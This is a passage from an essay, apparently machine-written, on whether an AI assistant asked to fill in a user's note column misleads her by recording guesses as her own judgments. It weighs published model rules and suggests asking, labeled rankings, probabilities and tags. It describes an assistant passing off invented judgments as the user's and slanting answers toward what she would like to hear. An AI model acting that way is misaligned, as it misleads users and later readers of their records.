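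*Who Shaped What?* (2026), the closest recent study of how people look back on work done with AI, concerns images rather than notes. Participants edited images with an AI tool, marked which parts they thought they or the AI had shaped, and then reviewed a history of the edits. Six of them reconsidered input they had overlooked or where an idea had come from. One had credited the AI with most of the work on some buildings, but changed the label to show a collaboration after seeing in the history that they had given specific opinions about how the buildings should look. The history reminded another participant of a forgotten request about a road, but they still thought the AI had mainly shaped the road.

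These participants had mostly forgotten their own contributions, which is the opposite of the administrator's likely mistake. Their reactions still suggest that a stored history can help people recall who asked for what, though they must still decide how much of the result is theirs. A log could show the administrator that the assistant wrote the sentence about the sample, but not whether she had already had the same doubt when she read the article.

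## What an assistant can do instead

The administrator can misremember a judgment or pass it on only if it is on the page, so the problem is easiest to prevent when the assistant answers her request. But she asked for the entries, and if the assistant does nothing wrong by supplying them, a different answer is at most a courtesy.

### Whether filling the column is dishonest

The case for the assistant is fairly strong. The administrator asked for seven entries and knows she didn't write them, so on that day nobody has a false belief about where they came from. People also accept ghostwriting in speeches, letters and memoirs, where "I" means the person who signs. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, gives the example of a user who wants invented government statistics for a satirical article. Under the spec, the model should supply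 them, because it isn't lying if the user has no reasonable expectation of truth.

Notes differ from speeches, though. A speaker commits herself to a position by delivering a speech, even if someone else wrote it. The importance column is more like a diary, because it is supposed to record what happened when the administrator read an article. If a man asks his secretary to fill in last Tuesday's page of his diary and the secretary invents a lunch, the page is false even though he asked for it. It will mislead anyone who later reads it to find out what happened that day, possibly including him.

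The entries may also mislead the administrator right away about what they are based on. She knows that the assistant wrote them, but not that nothing in her three notes supports them. If she wanted a prediction, she probably assumes that the assistant found something in the notes to go on, and seven confident entries with no caveat reinforce that assumption.

Her colleague knows even less and never agreed to anything. People keep notes to consult them later, so the column misleads people when they use it in the ordinary way. People can misuse any text, and someone could quote the satirist's statistics as real, but satire is normally read as satire. An assistant can foresee that the column will mislead people and can prevent it with little effort.

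So filling the column can be dishonest in a weaker sense than lying to the administrator, because it helps create a record that will probably mislead someone. That would change if she had said "write these as if they were mine, I'll go through them before anyone sees them", because she would then have asked for ghostwriting and taken on the job of checking it.

### What the developers' rules say

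In the 2025 version, OpenAI tells its models not to mislead users, developers or third parties. The rule covers false statements and the deliberate withholding of information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth. By that standard, an assistant that knows the administrator's notes don't bear on the sample should tell her. A user can override the rule only with an explicit instruction. The administrator asked for entries, but she didn't tell the assistant to conceal what they were based on.

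The same document lists kinds of question that may have no definitive answer, including questions about subjective experiences, private information and historical counterfactuals. A question about "what I would have found important" arguably falls into all three categories. The document also ranks answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. By that ranking, a blank row is better than a wrong guess, even a hedged one, but worse than a right guess.

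Models should generally assume that users have goals and preferences like those of an average, reasonable person, so they don't ask trivial questions. This is a sensible way to work out what someone is asking for, but an assistant that used it to fill in the column would put the average reader's judgments under the administrator's name.

OpenAI replaced that version on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values in situations their instructions don't address. The new version is organized around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means the model is truthful about what it knows, does and is uncertain about.

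KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes a new section on context that is more relevant to the administrator's problem. Under that section, the model should distinguish what a user said from what it inferred. It shouldn't save a one-time request as a lasting preference unless the user says so, and when something is unclear or sensitive, it should state its assumption or ask. An assistant that followed these rules could still guess that the administrator cares about sample size, but it couldn't treat that guess as something she had told it.

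*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the new version of the spec about people who might, for example, regret sending an angry email. The model can raise considerations and help them reflect, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they might eventually decide "as a decision the user has already made". The passage is about future decisions, but the objection seems to apply equally to a judgment the administrator might have made in the past.

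None of these passages covers what to do with a half-empty column. Mowshowitz considers the two versions similar in philosophy and practice, and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases. The user's request is a difficult case because doing what she asked and being honest about her notes would lead to different answers.

Anthropic's rules leave a similar question open. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says Anthropic wants Claude to be exceptionally helpful while also being honest, and to avoid deceptive actions. It allows what it calls performative assertions, statements that both sides understand are not the speaker's own view. Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* gives playing devil's advocate or another character as examples. Writing in the administrator's voice at her request could also count as a performative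 assertion. But the exception makes sense only if the audience knows about the performance, and her colleague doesn't.

Published rules also describe what developers aim for, and models don't always follow them. Before the October update, OpenAI measured how well its models complied with the Model Spec and found average rates from 72 percent for GPT-4o to 89 percent for GPT-5 Thinking. Those averages cover every kind of behavior in the document, so they don't show how often a model would leave the seven rows open.

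### Leaving the rows open and asking

The assistant could reply: "I've left the seven rows blank because your notes don't show how you'd mark them. What will you use the table for? If you give me a yes or no for each point, I can help you write up the reasons."

Two examples in OpenAI's 2025 version help show when an assistant should ask a question. If a user wants a Valentine's Day card for her husband, the assistant should first ask about him, since a generic card wouldn't be much use. If a user asks about colleges in Rochester, the assistant should answer for Rochester, New York, and offer to switch if she meant another one. The column is more like the card, because only the administrator knows what belongs in it.

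Asking costs her a reply and a little time for each row. Whether that is worth it depends on how likely a guess is to be wrong and what a wrong entry costs. For one row, asking is cheaper on average if

*m* < (1 − *p*) × (1 − *d*) × *L*

where *m* is the time she needs to mark the row, *p* is the probability that the assistant's guess is right, *d* is the probability that she catches a wrong guess, and *L* is the time she or others lose if she doesn't. Suppose marking a row takes 10 seconds, the guess has an even chance of being right, and she catches 40 percent of the wrong ones. Asking is then cheaper if an uncorrected mistake costs more than about 33 seconds. If the guess is right 80 percent of the time, the threshold rises to about 83 seconds.

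A colleague who leaves the minister's comment out of a board paper could easily lose more time than that. For notes that nobody will open again, *L* is close to zero, so a question is just a nuisance. The formula leaves out the annoyance of being interrupted, which is a reason not to ask. It also leaves out the time she would spend reading the assistant's entries, which makes asking more worthwhile.

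Asking her keeps her record free of judgments she didn't make. But it doesn't finish the table, and if she never replies, her colleague will receive a column with only three marks, though it will at least be accurate.

### Giving its own ranking

If she wants help deciding what matters, the assistant can offer an opinion and label it as one: "I'd put the small sample first, because we can't learn much about other schools from one. After that I'd put attendance, grades, sleep, the second trial, the minister's comment and the history. This order is based on my reading of the article, not on your notes."

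The word "I" now means the assistant, and she can judge the ranking by its reasons. In the 2025 version, OpenAI similarly recommends that the model explain its interpretation, assumptions and reasoning when a question is subjective. Unlike a list of yeses and noes, a ranking doesn't fit into her column as it stands, so she can't paste it there and end up with seven entries that look like hers, and she has to choose the cutoff between yes and no herself.

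The assistant shouldn't adjust the ranking to what it imagines a school administrator would like. According to Newsroom America, the 2026 version lets a user ask the model to take a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't infer that she wants one merely from what it thinks she would like to hear. An adjusted ranking would mix opinion with a prediction of what she would like, and she couldn't tell them apart.

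This answer takes her longer to use than a finished column, because she has to read the ranking and then mark the rows. It also doesn't protect her from influence. People who write with a one-sided assistant tend to take up the topics it raises, and she might care about the sample because the assistant put it first. But her "yes" would be a judgment she made, and the conversation would show what prompted it.

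### Predicting her marks

If she wants to know how she would probably have marked the rows, the assistant can predict each one, give a probability and say what the prediction is based on. The probabilities here are only illustrative:

| Point | Prediction | Chance of "yes" | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendance | Yes | 60% | Common concern in schools. Nothing in your notes. |
| Second trial | Yes | 60% | "This sank our last attempt" suggests that you may try again. |
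| Pupils' sleep | Yes | 55% | Main subject of the article. Nothing in your notes. |
| Grades | Yes | 55% | Common concern in schools. Nothing in your notes. |
| Small sample | No | 40% | Your three notes are about practical obstacles, not evidence. |
| Minister's comment | No | 30% | Nothing in your notes. |
| History of school hours | No | 10% | Background. No link to your notes. |

Two of these predictions differ from the entries the assistant originally wrote. When it has to cite her notes, the assistant judges the plans for a second trial to be more relevant to her and the small sample to be less relevant. The column of reasons also shows that the assistant had little evidence, since five of the seven rows cite nothing she wrote.

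The probabilities let her estimate how many mistakes to expect, which she couldn't do from a column of plain yeses and noes. Each prediction's chance of being right is the listed figure for a "yes" and 100 percent minus that figure for a "no". These chances add up to 4.5, so by its own estimate the assistant will get two or three of the seven rows wrong.

All of this depends on accurate probabilities, and three marks from her may be too few to provide them. For example, if she only writes something beside points she considers important, the best prediction for all seven open rows is "no". The assistant could ask her about this in one sentence, and her answer would improve the predictions more than further reasoning about school administrators.

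The reasons an assistant cites also call for some caution, because models can write a convincing case for whichever side they are given to argue. A quotation from her notes is easy to check, but whether it supports the prediction is a matter of judgment. For example, "this sank our last attempt" could equally mean that she has given up on the idea.

Predictions take longer to read than a finished column, and she still has to confirm or correct each one. But she can't mistake a guess for a report of what she thought as long as the probabilities and reasons stay attached. If she copies only the "Prediction" column into her notes, they will again contain guesses that look like her own judgments.

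### Letting her mark first

The assistant could also withhold its guesses until the user has made their own judgments. It might say, "Could you mark the seven rows yourself? A yes or no is enough. I'll then show you where my guesses differed, in case you want to look at any of those rows again."

For this to work, the assistant has to make its guesses before it sees her marks. A model that has already read her "no" for the sample can easily find reasons to have expected it. An app could store the guesses in a hidden column or have the model make them in a separate conversation. An assistant in an ordinary chat may have neither option, and it shouldn't pretend that it does. According to KIberblick, the 2026 version of OpenAI's rules forbids a model from saying that something has been saved unless it knows that it has.

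Suppose she marks the sample "no" but the assistant had guessed "yes". The assistant can show her its reason and ask whether she wants to reconsider. If she changes her mind, the notes should keep both marks, for example "No. Changed to yes after the assistant pointed out that it was one school." In six months, she may find that record more useful than either mark alone.

The comparison also tests how well the assistant predicts her marks, but seven rows are too few to show much. Someone flipping a coin for each row would match five or more of her seven marks about 23 percent of the time (29 of 128 possible outcomes), so she would need to repeat the comparison with several articles to judge the assistant with more confidence.

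This answer takes her more work than any of the others, because she does the work she wanted to hand over. But it is the only one that gets her own judgment before the assistant can influence it. It suits notes that will affect a decision, but it is excessive for notes on an article she read out of curiosity. In a shorter version, she would mark only two or three of the rows first. If the assistant gets those wrong, she has a reason to do the rest herself.

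### Filling the column with a tag on each entry

If she insists on a full column, the assistant can provide one and tag every entry it supplied, as in "Yes: one school can't tell us much. (Assistant's guess, not based on your notes.)" The reason no longer starts with "I found", so the entry wouldn't attribute a reaction to her even if the tag were lost.

An "AI-generated" tag is ambiguous, because the assistant may have chosen the "yes", written the explanation or only corrected the spelling. The assistant may supply an entry's judgment, its wording or both. If she says "yes, same bus contract as us" and the assistant turns it into a proper sentence, the assistant has supplied only the wording. The tag should mark judgments the assistant supplied, and a single note at the top of the table can cover the assistant's wording.

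If she later agrees with an entry, the assistant should update the tag instead of removing it. A tag such as "Assistant's guess, agreed in December" records her agreement without backdating it. Digital editions of old texts similarly record who is responsible for an editorial addition and how certain it is.

Tags make the table longer and uglier, but take her almost no time. They show her colleague which entries the assistant wrote, and remind her once she has forgotten. They help much less on the day itself, since she already knows the assistant wrote the entries and may accept a wrong one anyway.

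Since her request doesn't show which kind of help she wants, the best first reply is probably to leave her column as it is, give the assistant's own ranking beside it and ask what the table is for. She gets something useful immediately, and her notes still contain only her own judgments. In the 2025 version, OpenAI also advises models to ask and start work at the same time when feasible. If she answers "just fill it in", the assistant can use the tagged column.

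### Tools that keep authorship visible

An assistant that tags its own entries may miss one or describe it wrongly. Some programs record who entered each piece of text, so the user doesn't have to rely on the assistant's tags. Zindulka and colleagues describe HaLLMark, a research system that keeps a history of a writer's prompts and the AI's contributions, and IdeationWeb, which shows human and AI ideas in different colors on a kind of mind map. Some commercial apps do something similar. The text editor iA Writer can display text that the user has marked as AI-written differently from text they typed. Granola, an app that writes up meetings, shows the user's typed notes in black and its own additions in gray.

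Such a record has to start when the writing begins. In University of Bayreuth's *Bayreuth Study Reveals Memory Gaps Regarding AI-Generated Content* (2026), Tim Zindulka argues that it is unrealistic to expect students to disclose from memory how they used AI in their coursework, and that documenting the process from the outset works better. Zindulka and colleagues also note that academic journals may require disclosure for manuscripts drafted before the rule existed, and that courts may want to know which parts of a filing came from AI months after a lawyer submitted it.

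Color is an unreliable way to show who wrote a note. If the administrator pastes gray and black notes into an email as plain text, they become identical. Historians have long had a similar problem with restorations that lost their brackets on the way from one publication to the next. A separate history may be complete, but it stays in the app when the notes are copied elsewhere. In a table, a second column headed "Assistant's suggestions" is safer than color because it survives copying, printing and most changes of file format, as long as nobody deletes or merges it.

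These tools also track who produced the text, which isn't always who made the judgment. If the administrator reads the assistant's ranking in a chat window and then types "yes, small sample" into her table, the app will record the entry as her own typing. That may be correct if the ranking convinced her, but she may also have copied it without thinking. An app will also show her dictated remark about the bus contract as AI-written if the assistant typed the final sentence. The record can help her find entries to check, but it can't always show whose judgment an entry was.

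### AI drafts of police reports

Police reports have the same problem with much higher stakes. An officer writes in the first person about what they saw and did, and prosecutors, defense lawyers and judges rely on the report as evidence. Axon, which makes body cameras, sells Draft One, a tool that writes a first draft of the report from a camera's audio. The draft contains bracketed placeholders that the officer has to fill in or delete.

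A placeholder is harder to overlook than a blank row. The administrator's assistant could write "[your reason]" beside the small sample, and the table would look unfinished until she dealt with it. She might still delete the placeholder or type the first thing that came to mind, but any reason given there would be one she entered herself.

California regulated such reports in Senate Bill 524, which the governor signed in October 2025. Police agencies must have a policy requiring any report written wholly or partly with AI to say so and name the program. The officer must sign the report to confirm that they reviewed its contents and that the facts are true. The agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the AI and which recordings it worked from. Under the law, a draft doesn't count as the officer's statement.

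The disclosure alone is of limited use to a defense lawyer, because "written fully or in part using artificial intelligence" applies equally to a report with one AI-written sentence and a report with fifty. The stored draft is more informative, because anyone who can get it can compare it with the final report and see what the officer added, changed or left alone. But the comparison doesn't show whether the officer checked an unchanged sentence against their own memory or skimmed past it.

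The administrator could get most of this protection by saving a copy of her table before she asks for help. She could then compare her copy, which has three marks, with the assistant's version, which has ten, to see which seven judgments the assistant supplied. She wouldn't have to rely on the assistant's labels or her own memory, and a checker would have a copy with only her own marks.

### Whether anyone reads the labels

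One objection to this labeling is that it adds work and people will ignore it. OpenAI's 2025 version warns that asking users to confirm trivial actions could get them used to confirming everything. Seven identical tags in one table might have the same effect. Warning writers that AI tends to exaggerate opinions also didn't reliably change how often they edited its text, which suggests that labels can fail.

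That warning was about AI in general, while a tag is about one entry. The administrator can check her notes to see that "not based on your notes" is true. The closest evidence is that people caught a word inserted into their list more often after researchers had told them about an earlier insertion.

But that notice didn't mark the new word. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether tagging each supplied judgment changes what users accept, or what they later remember as their own. HaLLMark doesn't fill this gap. According to Zindulka and colleagues, its designers justified it on grounds of accountability, ownership and outside policies, not memory. So it is too early to say that tags work, or to dismiss them because general warnings didn't.

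Unlike a warning, a tag can also be useful after the administrator ignores it, because it stays in the table. Six months later, she or her colleague may want to know who marked the minister's comment unimportant, and the tag will show them. Software can also use the tags, for instance to hide the assistant's entries before a board meeting or to keep them out of the assistant's memory of her preferences.

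Tagging only the supplied judgments also keeps the work small. In the administrator's table, that means seven short tags on ten rows.
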